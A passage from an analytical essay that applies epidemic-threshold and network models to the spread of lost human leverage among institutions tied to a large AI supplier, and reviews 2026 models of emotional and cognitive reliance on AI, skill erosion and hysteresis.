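Now add one supplier with a tie to every organisation, and let h be its chance of being in the lost state. For the fastest-growing pattern,

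λx = 4x + h and λh = 100x.

Substituting h = 100x/λ into the first equation gives λ² − 4λ − 100 = 0, so λ1 = 2 + √104 ≈ 12.2. The threshold falls to 1/12.2, or about 0.08.

The supplier adds 100 ties to the existing 200. If the organisations had instead formed 100 extra ties among themselves, each would have six, λ1 would be 6 and the threshold would be 0.17. Concentrating the new ties on one supplier lowers the threshold much further, because a loss that reaches the supplier can spread to 100 customers, and any of them can pass it back.

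At a ratio β/g of 0.15, losses among the original 100 organisations would die out, because R0 is 0.6. Adding the supplier raises R0 to 1.8, even though the organisations' own ties and the rate at which people win leverage back stay the same. The full equations then settle with about 18 per cent of the organisations in the lost state at any time, and a 73 per cent chance that the supplier is also in that state.

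### A threshold from the number of ties

A complete map of ties between institutions would be hard to obtain. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2000) uses less information by grouping nodes by their number of ties, k, and assuming that all nodes with the same k behave alike. The chance that a randomly chosen tie leads to a particular node is proportional to that node's k.

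Let Θ be the chance that a random tie leads to a node in the lost state. While losses are rare, a node with k ties is in that state with probability (β/g)kΘ. Averaging this over the nodes at the ends of random ties has to give Θ again:

Θ = (β/g)Θ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of ties and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. The threshold is therefore ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

For the 100 organisations without a supplier, the degree-based threshold is 4/16 = 0.25, the same as before. With the supplier, 100 nodes have five ties and one has 100, so the degree-based threshold is 600/12,500 = 0.048, while the eigenvalue threshold is 0.082. The degree-based figure is too low because the method treats ties as randomly connected. The supplier holds 100 of the 600 ends of ties, so the calculation counts about 17 of its ties as leading back to itself. The error is larger in a pure star, where every tie runs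 to the centre. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated a star with 10,000 outer nodes, for which the eigenvalue threshold is 0.01 and the degree-based one is 0.0002. The change from extinction to persistence came at the eigenvalue threshold.

In other networks, the degree-based threshold is too high. Many large networks roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with k ties falls in proportion to k^−γ. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains that λ1 is then roughly the larger of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ and the square root of the largest number of ties. If γ is between 2 and 2.5, the first is larger and the two thresholds agree. Above 2.5, the largest hub determines λ1. Above 3, the degree-based threshold settles at a fixed value as the network grows, while 1/λ1 keeps falling towards zero because the largest hub keeps growing. *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible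 model on networks* (Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2012) compared both thresholds with large simulations and found that the eigenvalue threshold was generally more accurate. It usually scaled correctly with network size, but was often off by a constant factor.

Everything so far assumes that recovered organisations can lose leverage again. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, also simulated permanent immunity, on networks with γ = 4.5. There the degree-based threshold, about 0.31, was much closer to the results than the eigenvalue predictions, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.11. Hubs matter so much in the model without immunity because their neighbours can keep reinfecting them, which immunity prevents. *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* (2015) reports that even temporary immunity restores a fixed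 threshold in large networks with γ above 3. So if a scandal at a large supplier led to a law that permanently kept people in charge of it, using 1/λ1 as the threshold would overstate the danger afterwards.

A very low threshold doesn't imply large losses either. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold at all in infinitely large networks with γ = 3, but very few nodes were infected when transmission was weak. In a network where each new node arrives with three ties, their formula for the infected share is about 2e^(−1/(3β/g)), which gives 7 per cent when β/g is 0.1 and a quarter of one per cent when it is 0.05. They offered this as an explanation for an old puzzle, why some computer viruses survived for a long time but infected only a tiny fraction of computers. Among 814 viruses recorded between 1996 and 2000, the main types typically survived for between six and 14 months, although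 software against a new virus was usually available within days or weeks.

### Which organisations carry the losses

The eigenvector for λ1 gives the proportions of the fastest-growing pattern of losses. In the illustration, h is 8.2 times x, so the supplier is about eight times as likely as any customer to be in the lost state when β/g is close to the threshold. With β/g 10 per cent above the threshold, the full equations give the supplier an 18 per cent chance of being in that state and each customer a 2.5 per cent chance. Without the supplier, the threshold would be higher, and with β/g 10 per cent above it, 9 per cent of organisations would be in the lost state.

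Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012), in *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks*, call an eigenvector localised when a few nodes hold most of its weight. To measure this, they scale the eigenvector so that the squares of its entries sum to one, then sum the fourth powers. The result is 1/N if all N nodes have equal weight and 1 if a single node has all of it. It is 0.01 for the 100 organisations alone and 0.17 with the supplier included, which is about the value for six equally weighted nodes.

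A strong tie can concentrate the eigenvector, just as a hub can. Goltsev and colleagues analysed a network of 40,421 physicists in which the weight of a tie reflected how closely two people had worked together. The eigenvector was concentrated on two physicists whose tie had a weight of 34.3, against an average of 0.51. When they ignored the weights, the concentration disappeared. A researcher who recorded which institutions deal with one another, but not how much, could therefore look for persistent losses in the wrong place.

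Goltsev and colleagues conclude that when a network's leading eigenvector is localised, a disease just above 1/λ1 stays on a few nodes, and a real epidemic needs more transmission. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras had argued the opposite for large random networks, where the hub and its neighbours act as a lasting source of infection that eventually spreads to a fixed fraction of all nodes. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2013) also accounts for hubs that reinfect one another over long distances. Later proofs support Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's position for very large power-law networks, where infection persists for an extremely long time at any positive transmission rate.

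But the infected fraction can be tiny. For γ = 4, bounds in the 2014 review imply that halving a low transmission rate cuts this fraction to between an eighth and a thirty-second of what it was. I think Goltsev and colleagues' picture, in which losses persist around a large supplier and only occasionally spread far beyond it, is more useful for a few thousand institutions over a few decades.

Below the threshold, the total number of losses also depends on where the first one occurs. At a β/g of 0.05, one outside loss at an ordinary organisation leads to about 1.9 losses in total, counting itself, compared with about 10.5 for one at the supplier. In the three-domain illustration, the starting point made little difference because every domain had equally strong links to the others.

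### What is proved and what is approximate

The equation for p_i multiplies the chance that people still have leverage over one organisation by the chance that they have lost it over its neighbour, as if the two were independent. *The N-intertwined SIS epidemic network model* (Van Mieghem, 2011) describes this mean-field step as the model's only approximation. Connected organisations tend to be in the lost state together, so some transmission has no effect because the neighbour is already in that state, and the approximation therefore overstates the spread.

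*Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (Van Mieghem, 2014) shows that the true probabilities can never grow faster than the linear equations allow. Losses must therefore die out quickly if β/g is below 1/λ1, whether or not recovery brings immunity and whether ties run one way or both. The true threshold can be higher than 1/λ1 but not lower, which rules out the degree-based figure of 0.048 in the supplier example.

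In a finite network, every loss ends eventually, because sooner or later all the organisations happen to recover at once. The threshold separates processes that end soon from those that could outlast any institution. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, prove that below 1/λ1 the average time to extinction is at most

(ln N + 1)/(1 − λ1β/g),

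measured in average durations of a loss. With 100 organisations and an R0 of 0.8, the limit is 28 durations, even if every organisation starts in the lost state. With 10,000 organisations it is 51. If a loss lasts four years, these limits are 112 and 204 years, so "quickly" is a statement about how the time grows with the size of the network and may be little comfort to the people in it.

Above 1/λ1, neither persistence nor quick recovery is guaranteed. If two organisations have a single tie so strong that β/g is 1.1, then λ1 is 1 and R0 is 1.1, so the process looks self-sustaining. But with only two organisations, there is soon a time when both have recovered. A chain that starts with one loss lasts on average 1 + 1.1/2 = 1.55 times as long as a single loss. The eigenvalue test would wrongly indicate that the process sustains itself, and something similar could happen with the two physicists.

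Stars are a less extreme case. Ganesh and colleagues prove that a loss on a large star dies out fairly quickly even when β/g is a fixed multiple c of 1/λ1. Suppose a supplier has 10,000 customers, who have no ties to one another, and c is 2. While the supplier is in the lost state, about 200 customers are too. When the supplier recovers, each of those customers has about a 2 per cent chance of passing the loss back before recovering. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−4), or 2 per cent. The loss may therefore return dozens of times before it ends, which helps explain why infections looked persistent in the simulated star. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) derives tighter conditions by tracking pairs of neighbours as well as single nodes.

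Ganesh and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees long survival, based on how many ties lead out of any group of nodes. Suppose the 100 organisations form a circle, each with ties to the two nearest on either side. Only six ties lead out of a block of 50 neighbours, or 0.12 per member, so the condition for groups of up to that size requires a β/g above 8.3. Quick extinction is guaranteed only below 0.25, and neither result applies between those values. If each organisation's four ties went to random others instead, many more would lead out of each block and the gap would be narrower, although λ1 would still be 4.

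### One-way ties and unequal recovery

A large AI supplier probably influences its customers more than any one of them influences it. Let a customer's loss affect the supplier at only a fraction w of the strength with which the supplier's loss affects the customer. The equation for the eigenvalue becomes

λ² − 4λ − 100w = 0.

If w is 0.1, λ1 is 5.7 and the threshold is 0.17. If w is zero, λ1 is 4 and the threshold is 0.25, the same as if the supplier didn't exist. A supplier that nobody can influence may do great damage to all 100 customers, but only as a source of outside pressure. A supplier lowers the threshold only if its customers' losses affect it in turn, for instance because customers that have dismissed their own experts can no longer check its work.

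Recovery rates can also differ between organisations. According to *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014), the stability test for the Jacobian F − V still applies, with βA as F and each organisation's recovery rate on the diagonal of V. Suppose that, in the original example with two-way ties, people win back leverage over the supplier four times as fast as over its customers. The threshold, still measured against the customers' recovery rate, then rises from 0.08 to 0.14, so a regulator could raise it without cutting any ties.

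### Which cuts help most

Cutting a single tie lowers λ1 by approximately twice the product of the eigenvector's entries at its two ends. In the example, a tie between the supplier and a customer counts about eight times as much as a tie between two customers. Larger changes need a new calculation:

| Change to the network of 100 organisations and one supplier | λ1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 0.08 |
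| Cut all 200 ties among the organisations | 10 | 0.10 |
| Give every organisation a second supplier, with ties of full strength | 16.3 | 0.06 |
| Divide each organisation's dependence equally between two suppliers | 9.3 | 0.11 |
| Split the supplier into five, with 20 customers each | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Remove the supplier | 4 | 0.25 |

Ending all direct contact among the organisations helps less than splitting up the supplier. Adding a second supplier makes matters worse if the organisations come to depend on it as heavily as on the first, even though many would see it as insurance. It helps only if it reduces their dependence on the first.

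The best node to remove isn't always the one with the most ties. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of two equal, tightly connected groups joined by a single bridge node. Removing the bridge lowers λ1 by 0.0315, about twice as much as removing a member of either group, but λ1 starts at 6.8, so even the best removal lowers it by less than half a per cent. Each group can sustain an infection alone, even if the other is dealt with.

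*Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading* (Pastor-Satorras and Castellano, 2018) reports that in most real networks the eigenvector is concentrated either on the largest hub and its neighbours or on the most densely connected core. The success of simple targeted immunisation depends heavily on which it is. Breaking up a dominant supplier, for example, would do little if losses mainly circulated within a dense group of ministries, consultancies and newspapers.

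Limiting how many ties each organisation has can give some protection, even without a full map of the network. If all ties are equally strong, λ1 can't exceed the largest number of ties that any organisation has, so the threshold would be at least 0.05 if no organisation had more than 20. λ1 is also at least the square root of that largest number, so a supplier with 10,000 customers makes λ1 at least 100, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

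### Institutions that change their ties

All these calculations hold the network fixed, but institutions change suppliers, advisers and sources. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras raise this problem for disease. Contacts between people usually change quickly, so a hub can't keep exchanging an infection with the same neighbours, and the degree-based threshold then applies. Contracts and working relationships between institutions often last for years, perhaps as long as the losses do, so neither threshold clearly applies.

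Exchanging partners at random wouldn't protect the 100 organisations. If each still had four ties and the same supplier, the mean-field calculation would give the same 12.2. Customers would be far better protected if they suspended their ties to the supplier whenever people lost leverage over it, and resumed them once people regained that leverage. Losses could still reach the supplier but couldn't spread back from it, so the threshold would return to 0.25. This would only work if customers could notice the loss quickly and manage without the supplier in the meantime.

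An organisation that has lost its own experts may instead find it easiest to move to the largest supplier, which everybody else already uses. Suppose that β/g is 0.1 and that five suppliers have 20 customers each, so that R0 is 0.69. If all the customers move to one supplier, R0 rises to 1.22. Losses that would have died out now sustain themselves, although neither the transmission rate along a tie nor the recovery rate has changed.

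## Epidemic models of reliance on AI

In the network calculations, people won leverage back at the same rate however many organisations were in the lost state. In two 2026 models of reliance on chatbots, returning to independence instead gets harder as reliance spreads, so a population can settle into heavy reliance even when R0 is below one.

### Casual use, dependence and human support

Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* (2026) models people's use of AI for advice, reassurance or emotional support. It divides the population into those who rely mainly on other people (a share h), those who use AI casually (e) and those who depend on it (a). A fourth quantity, relational capital (c), measures how much human support is available, trusted and satisfying, from 0 for none to 1 for full support. Its inclusion is based partly on evidence that flattering chatbots make users feel understood,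 while later conversations with people take more effort and satisfy them less.

The equations are

e′ = Λ(e + a)h − (κ + δ)e

a′ = κe − Γa

c′ = ρh(1 − c) − σ(a + θe)c.

People start using AI casually through contact with existing users, so adoption depends on the numbers of users (e + a) and non-users (h). Casual users become dependent at rate κ or return to human support at rate δ. Dependent users return to human support at rate Γ. Relational capital grows when people support one another and shrinks as they turn to AI instead.

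The feedback comes from two rates that depend on c:

Λ = β0 + β1(1 − c) and Γ = γ0 + γ1c.

When human support is weak, people start using AI faster and dependent users take longer to stop.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | Adoption pressure from existing users when human support is intact | 0.2465 |
| β1 | Extra adoption pressure when no human support is left | 0.60 |
| κ | Rate at which casual users become dependent | 0.333 |
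| δ | Rate at which casual users stop | 0.15 |
| γ0 | Rate at which dependent users stop without human support | 0.05 |
| γ1 | Addition to that rate when human support is intact | 0.45 |
| ρ | Rate at which relational capital rebuilds | 1 |
| σ | Rate at which dependence erodes it | 1 |
| θ | Erosion from casual use, relative to dependence | 0.5 |

Wang chose these values to illustrate the mathematics, and they have no stated unit of time.

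### Adding up the time in each state

A new user stays casual for 1/(κ + δ), or about 2.07 units of time on average. About 69 per cent of casual users then become dependent, which is κ/(κ + δ). With human support intact, dependence lasts 1/(γ0 + γ1), or two units, so it adds 0.69 × 2 = 1.38 units to the average. Altogether a new user spends 3.45 units of time using AI, and draws in others at the rate β0 throughout:

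R0 = β0 [1/(κ + δ) + κ/(κ + δ) × 1/(γ0 + γ1)] = 0.2465 × 3.45 = 0.85.

The method is the same as for fresh and entrenched losses in the three-domain model. We can't learn anything about real chatbots from this result, because Wang chose β0 so that R0 would equal 0.85.

With no human support, dependence lasts 1/0.05 = 20 units of time. The average user then spends 15.9 units using AI and draws in others at a rate of 0.2465 + 0.60 = 0.8465, so the reproduction number is 13.4. Longer use contributes a factor of 4.6 to this increase, and faster adoption a factor of 3.4. This figure is a worst case because it holds c at zero while almost nobody uses AI, whereas in the full model human support would start to recover at once.

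With these values, casual users stop at a rate of 0.15, while dependent users with good human support stop at 0.5. Wang shows that faster progression to dependence raises R0 only if casual users stop sooner than dependent ones. Here dependent users stop sooner, so a more addictive chatbot would, oddly, lower R0 while making a larger share of its users dependent. This R0 reflects how many people use AI for support, not how much harm they suffer.

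### Backward bifurcation

In the simple epidemic model, an effective reproduction number that begins below one stays there, because each infection leaves fewer people to infect. In Wang's model, growing reliance also reduces human support, which makes each remaining person easier to draw in and each user slower to stop. The effective number rises if this loss of support outweighs the shrinking supply of people left to draw in, and falls if it doesn't.

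The two effects are easiest to compare at the threshold, where β0 is 0.29 and R0 is one. The comparison assumes that one per cent of the population begins to rely on AI.

1. These users soon divide into about 60 per cent casual and 40 per cent dependent.
2. Casual use does half as much damage as dependence, so relational capital falls by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7 of a percentage point.
3. The fall raises adoption pressure by 1.45 per cent and the average time a user spends on AI by 0.25 per cent. Each user would now draw in 1.7 per cent more people.
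4. The number of people left to draw in has fallen by 1 per cent.

The effective number therefore rises by about 0.7 per cent. If R0 starts slightly below one, a modest amount of reliance lifts the effective number to one, and reliance above that level keeps growing. This is called a backward bifurcation because, on a graph of equilibria against R0, the curve that starts at the threshold bends back towards lower values of R0. In an ordinary epidemic model the curve bends forward, and infection can last only above the threshold.

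Wang derives the general criterion by a longer route. Rearranged to match the steps above, it is

(σ/ρ) × (κ + θΓ1)/(κ + Γ1) × [β1/β* + κγ1/(Γ1(κ + Γ1))] > 1,

where Γ1 = γ0 + γ1 and β* is the value of β0 at which R0 is one. The first two factors give the human support lost per unit of reliance. The bracket gives the proportional rise in new users per unit of support lost. With Wang's values the left-hand side is 1.7.

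At an R0 of 0.85, the equations have three equilibria:

| | No reliance | Tipping point | High reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 0% | 12% | 26% |
| Dependent users | 0% | 9% | 48% |
| People who rely on human support | 100% | 78% | 25% |
| Relational capital | 1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Reproduction number at that level of capital, if nearly everyone still relied on people | 0.85 | 1.27 | 3.93 |
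| Effective number | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

The states with no reliance and high reliance are both stable, so the model is bistable. Wang calls the high-reliance state a trap. The tipping point between the two states is unstable, because a population slightly to one side of it moves further away. In the high-reliance state, three-quarters of the population rely on AI at an R0 of 0.85, whereas the simple model with reinfection would need an R0 of 3.9 to keep the same share infected.

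The trap first appears at an R0 of about 0.69, with about 56 per cent of the population using AI for support and 31 per cent dependent. A population that starts with no reliance wouldn't get there by itself. If β0 rose slowly, little would change until R0 passed one, and then reliance would climb to about 79 per cent. Lowering R0 to 0.95 or 0.8 wouldn't reverse this, because it would have to fall below 0.69. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, makes high reliance much easier to prevent than to reverse.

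### Small shocks, large shocks and steady pressure

After a small increase in reliance, human support is still strong enough for users to leave faster than they draw others in, but a large increase weakens support enough to reverse this. In Wang's equations, if human support is intact and nobody is dependent, the threshold is about 21 per cent of the population taking up casual use at once. If half of human support has already gone, the threshold falls to about 15 per cent. Wang's examples of large shocks include the sudden release of a highly personalised, flattering AI system and a local collapse of human support.

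Just past the tipping point, the system moves away from it slowly. The distance grows at about 3.4 per cent per unit of time, so it takes about 20 units to double, whereas dependence with good human support lasts only two. Someone watching a survey of AI use could easily mistake this slow drift for a plateau.

The equations leave out adoption that doesn't depend on existing users. If nobody uses AI, nobody starts, and human support recovers even from a complete collapse. In reality, people may also take up AI because companies advertise or their products improve. Suppose that, in addition, a small share of the people who still rely on human support adopt AI for such reasons in each unit of time. With Wang's other values unchanged, the low-reliance state disappears once this share exceeds roughly 0.23 per cent. Reliance then rises slowly past 11 per cent and continues towards the trap, although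 R0 is still 0.85 and there was never a large shock.

This is a more serious problem for the reproduction number as a test than the one that arose with three domains. In the subcritical case of that model, steady outside pressure produced a level of loss proportional to the pressure. With a tipping point, slightly higher pressure can make the level of loss several times higher.

### What would guarantee recovery

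Wang proves that a population recovers from any starting point if the reproduction number is below one even with no human support left, that is, if

(β0 + β1)(γ0 + κ)/((κ + δ)γ0) < 1.

The proof compares the real process with a worst case in which adoption is always as fast as possible and exit from dependence is always as slow as possible. If reliance dies out in the worst case, it must also die out in the real process, and human support then rebuilds.

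With Wang's values, the left-hand side is 13.4. Removing the extra adoption pressure (β1 = 0) would lower it only to 3.9. For it to fall to one, dependent users without human support would also have to stop at a rate of about 0.35 instead of 0.05, so that dependence lasted about three units of time instead of twenty.

But the condition is much stricter than necessary, and a regulator who used it as a target would do far more than the model requires. Lowering β1 from 0.60 to 0.49 is enough to remove the trap at an R0 of 0.85, although the left-hand side of the condition is still 11.7. Halving σ, the rate at which reliance erodes human support, would also remove the trap, and σ doesn't appear in the condition.

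Neither change affects R0, because β1 and σ have no influence while human support is intact. Two populations could therefore have the same perfectly measured R0 of 0.85, yet only one of them could get stuck. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how quickly people with little human support take up AI and how long they then depend on it. They could do this without waiting for society to deteriorate, since many people are already isolated. Wang suggests repeated surveys of loneliness, perceived support and willingness to ask other people for advice.

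### Ties between groups

Wang also places the model on a network whose nodes are groups, such as classrooms, workplaces or online communities. Members of one group can take up AI because members of another use it. The reproduction number keeps the same form, with β0 replaced by β0 + ηλ1, where η is the strength of this exposure and λ1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of ties between groups.

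Wang's example has 30 groups in two tightly connected communities of 15, with three weak ties between them. Wang scales the ties so that λ1 is one. Setting η to 0.08 raises adoption pressure from 0.2465 to 0.3265 and R0 from 0.85 to 1.13. R0 reaches one when η is 0.0435. In the simulation, a small amount of reliance in one group fades if the groups are separate. With the ties in place, it spreads to both communities and nearly every group ends up in the trap. In the simple model with reinfection, an R0 of 1.13 would keep only 11 per cent of people infected. More than half end up dependent in Wang's example, because the feedback determines how far reliance grows once R0 is high enough for it to take off.

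This increase has little to do with the shape of the network, unlike the effect of adding a large supplier to 100 organisations. A single well-mixed population with an adoption pressure of 0.3265 would have the same R0. The ties between groups raise R0 because they add to the exposure each group already has. If people have limited time, and contact with other groups replaces contact within their own, R0 could rise by less or not at all.

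### The cognitive virus model

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, including David Krakauer and Michael Levin, 2026) models reliance on AI for thinking, while Wang models reliance on it for emotional support. It also divides people into three states. Uncoupled people make little or no use of language models. Coupled users work with them regularly but can still reason, check answers and manage alone. Persistently dependent users rely on the model for mental work they used to do themselves.

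In Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026), Solé defines dependence as beginning when taking the tool away reveals that a person has lost an ability they used to have, regardless of how often they use AI. Solé would be cautious about applying this definition to programming, navigation or translation, where people have always used tools that may extend what they can do. Dependence in this sense is close to a loss of leverage as defined here, since both are measured as a reduction from an earlier level.

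People become coupled to AI through the habits of their peers, instructions from employers and schools, and marketing. They may then give it up or become dependent on it. Dependent users can regain autonomy through training, professional rules that require them to verify their work, or software that makes them think before it answers.

The model adds collective reinforcement to a standard epidemic model. People find it easier to reason independently when those around them do so too, because schools and workplaces then reward it and give them practice. As more people hand their thinking to AI, this support weakens for everyone else. According to Primary, two stable states become possible when the strength of this reinforcement exceeds the rate at which people would abandon the technology anyway.

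A one-variable equation, much simpler than the three-state model, shows how such a condition can arise. Let x be the share of people who rely on AI, b the transmission rate and g the rate at which they stop without help. Let r be the strength of the support they get from independent people. Suppose that this support falls with the square of the independent share, because a person needs both independent colleagues and a workplace that values them, and both become rarer. Then

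x′ = bx(1 − x) − gx − rx(1 − x)².

When x is small, people stop at the rate g + r, so R0 = b/(g + r). Setting x′ to zero and writing u for 1 − x, the other equilibria satisfy

ru² − bu + g = 0.

The product of the two solutions is g/r. For both to lie between zero and one, r must be greater than g, as in the three-state model. Transmission must also be at least 2√(gr), or no real solution exists.

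With g = 0.1 and r = 0.4, for example, invasion requires b to exceed 0.5, but a stable high-reliance state exists from b = 0.4 upward. At b = 0.45, R0 is 0.9. Reliance that starts below 18 per cent then dies out, while reliance that starts above that level settles at 70 per cent. If r were only 0.05, reliance would rise smoothly from zero as b passed the invasion threshold and fall smoothly as b came back down.

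KopalniaWiedzy.pl's *Wielkie modele językowe jako wirus poznawczy*, a Polish account of the study, also reports that once a population has crossed the threshold, removing the pressure to use AI may not be enough to bring it back, and that doing so requires a much larger change.

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* warns in its abstract of "abrupt losses in cognitive competence". According to News Millenium's *Científicos modelan los LLM como un "virus cognitivo"* (2026), the researchers built this loss into the model as an illustrative assumption and don't present it as a general finding about language models. They think people's abilities could stay the same or improve where AI supports learning. The model can therefore show how habits might change abruptly, but not that people would be less capable afterwards.

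### Cognitive immunization

Solé and colleagues use the term "cognitive immunization" for measures that reduce transmission and make dependence easier to reverse. These measures are meant to protect people against dependence while letting them go on using AI. The measures News Millenium lists are doing tasks without assistance, deliberately spending periods offline, checking answers, and teaching with a model that helps with an exercise but doesn't complete it.

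Practising independent reasoning is only loosely comparable to vaccination. One injection can protect somebody for years, while a person who stops practising loses the benefit, so practice is more like a higher recovery rate that people have to keep up. The comparison works better for the collective effect, because someone who keeps reasoning independently makes it easier for others to do so, much as a vaccinated person protects the neighbours. An experiment on isolated individuals could therefore underestimate the benefit of training a whole school or profession.

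According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, the analysis finds that people can limit dependence without making AI less popular. Wang's model gives some support to this. If casual use did no damage to human support (θ = 0), the trap at an R0 of 0.85 would disappear, even though R0 and the harm from dependence would be unchanged. The left-hand side of the criterion for a backward bifurcation would fall from 1.7 to 0.97, just below the threshold of one. The trap therefore depends heavily on whether occasional use wears away what people need to manage without AI, and Wang simply chose θ = 0.5.

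### Disempowerment spirals

Both models are mathematical versions of an older idea about why people fail to stop something that is obviously getting worse. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* defines these spirals as feedback loops in which a threat reduces an actor's capacity to respond to it. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system that would fight it. A criminal organisation makes its next crime easier by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, and a cult cuts its members off from friends who might help them leave.

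The essay distinguishes three capacities that a threat can weaken: reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting others to help). Solé and colleagues' model is mainly about reasoning. In Wang's model, the weakened capacity is closer to implementation, since a dependent user may want to stop but have nobody to turn to. Neither model includes the kind of coordination that matters most for politics, because nobody in them can see reliance rising and pass a law. People stop relying on AI one at a time, at rates that depend on their surroundings. Both models are therefore probably too pessimistic about a society whose institutions still work, and possibly too optimistic about one whose institutions AI has also weakened.

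*Disempowerment spirals* argues that the point of no return usually comes well before the actor has lost everything, so analysts should pay more attention to the early stages than to the late ones. Wang's example fits this pattern, since most relational capital remains at the tipping point.

The essay also warns that a threat which weakens someone's general capacities leaves them open to other threats. In Wang's model, anything that reduces human support has this effect, whether or not it involves AI. After a pandemic that kept people apart, an increase in AI use that would once have been harmless could push the population into the trap.

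A spiral in the essay's sense can lack a point of no return. With β1 at 0.49 instead of 0.60, reliance on AI still weakens the support that helps people stop relying on it, so the definition still applies, but there is no high-reliance state to get stuck in. The essay's examples are mostly cases in which the feedback turned out to be strong. Cults that lose their members and gangs that the police break up are less memorable, even if the same mechanisms were at work.

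### From reliance to leverage

Neither Wang nor Solé and colleagues fitted their model to data. KopalniaWiedzy.pl notes that the cognitive virus model comes with no experiment on skill loss and no estimate of how fast a real society would change. We therefore don't know whether a tipping point exists, or whether any population is near one.

Even a well-measured model of reliance would not show how people's economic and political leverage changes. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort every evening can still vote, strike or change employers, while a warehouse worker who has never used one can lose all bargaining power when the employer buys robots. Reliance can also increase leverage, as when a tenant uses a language model to write a legal objection that would otherwise have needed a lawyer. Reliance most plausibly reduces leverage when people depend on AI for the judgement they need to exercise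 control, as when officials can no longer assess a supplier's advice themselves.

The form of the equations could still be useful for modeling leverage, with c standing for whatever helps people reverse a loss, such as independent courts, a free press or strong unions. Researchers would need to know how long losses last where these institutions are strong and where they are weak, and how much each loss weakens the institutions.

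## Simulations of skill loss and the conditions for return

Unlike the epidemic models of reliance, two models from late 2026 give each person their own skill level and assume that people choose how to work based on how well others are doing. A return to independent work can then spread from person to person, as adoption does, so it has its own reproduction number.

### Copying successful peers

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, describe a population in which everybody does the same kind of task, such as writing or programming, either alone or with AI. If a fully skilled person working alone earns 1, the payoffs are

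working alone: s

working with AI: B − cx.

Here s is the person's own skill, B is the benefit of AI, x is the share of the population using it, and c measures crowding. People who use similar AI systems produce similar work, so where originality matters, each extra user makes everyone's AI-assisted work worth less.

Skill grows with practice and erodes with AI use:

working alone: s′ = ε(1 − s)

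working with AI: s′ = ε(η − s).

The rate ε sets how fast skills change, and η is the skill that people keep however long they rely on AI. From time to time, each person compares earnings with someone chosen at random and tends to adopt the other person's way of working if it pays better. A few people also switch at random, at rate m. Copying a way of working doesn't transfer the skill behind it, so a long-term AI user who imitates a successful expert earns very little at first.

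To find when adoption reinforces itself, suppose that people who work alone are no more skilled than average. Average skill settles at 1 − (1 − η)x, so the advantage of AI over working alone is

B − cx − [1 − (1 − η)x] = B − 1 + Γx, where Γ = (1 − η) − c.

More AI use lowers average skill, which makes AI relatively more attractive, but it also makes AI output less distinctive. The first effect is larger when Γ is positive. Random switching works against it by pulling the population towards an even split. For a level of adoption x to stay constant, the benefit has to be

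B = 1 − Γx + m(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)).

Steady states are stable where this curve rises with x and unstable where it falls. Its slope is −Γ + m[1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²], and the bracket is never less than 8, its value at x = ½. The curve can therefore fall somewhere, leaving a stable state on either side, only if

Γ > 8m.

In the main example, c is 0.25, η is 0 and m is 0.002, so Γ is 0.75, well above 8m (0.016).

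### Hysteresis

If the benefit of AI (B) rises slowly in this example, hardly anybody uses AI until B reaches about 0.925, when adoption jumps to nearly everyone. If B later falls, adoption stays high until B is down to about 0.325. When B is 0.6, about 0.5 per cent of people use AI if B has risen from a low level, and about 99.4 per cent do if it has fallen from a high one. Wang's model of emotional reliance shows the same hysteresis.

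In the high-adoption state, at a benefit of 0.6, each person earns 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, whereas each would earn 1 in a population of experts. People stay in this state because someone who has lost all skill would earn even less in the first days of working alone.

The gap between the two jump points is probably much too wide, because it assumes that people who work alone have only average skill. Frigerio and colleagues also simulated 4,000 people who each kept their own skill. Those who worked alone stayed in practice, so their earnings fell less as AI spread. This changes the feedback to

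(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c,

where ρ is the speed at which skills change relative to the speed at which people switch. With ρ near 1, the jumps come at about 0.96 on the way up and 0.79 on the way down, and they disappear altogether once ρ reaches about 2.8. Nearly all of the correction is to the point of return. The price is inequality, since people who stick to one way of working for a long time end up either highly skilled or with almost no skill.

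### The reproduction number of return

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, works out what one person can achieve by giving up AI when everybody else uses it. The model is similar, and the simplest version leaves out crowding and random switching. People reconsider how they work at rate r. They then look at one other person and, if that person works differently, copy them with probability

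½ + ½w(the other's earnings − their own),

where w measures how much earnings matter to the decision.

Suppose that everybody has relied on AI for so long that no skill is left, and one person stops. After time t this person's skill is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of relearning. At skill s, the person goes back to AI at the rate (r/2)[1 + w(B − s)] and converts AI users at the rate (r/2)[1 + w(s − B)]. Let T be the average time before going back, and s̄ the average skill over that time. Each person who stops goes back once, so

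T(r/2)[1 + w(B − s̄)] = 1.

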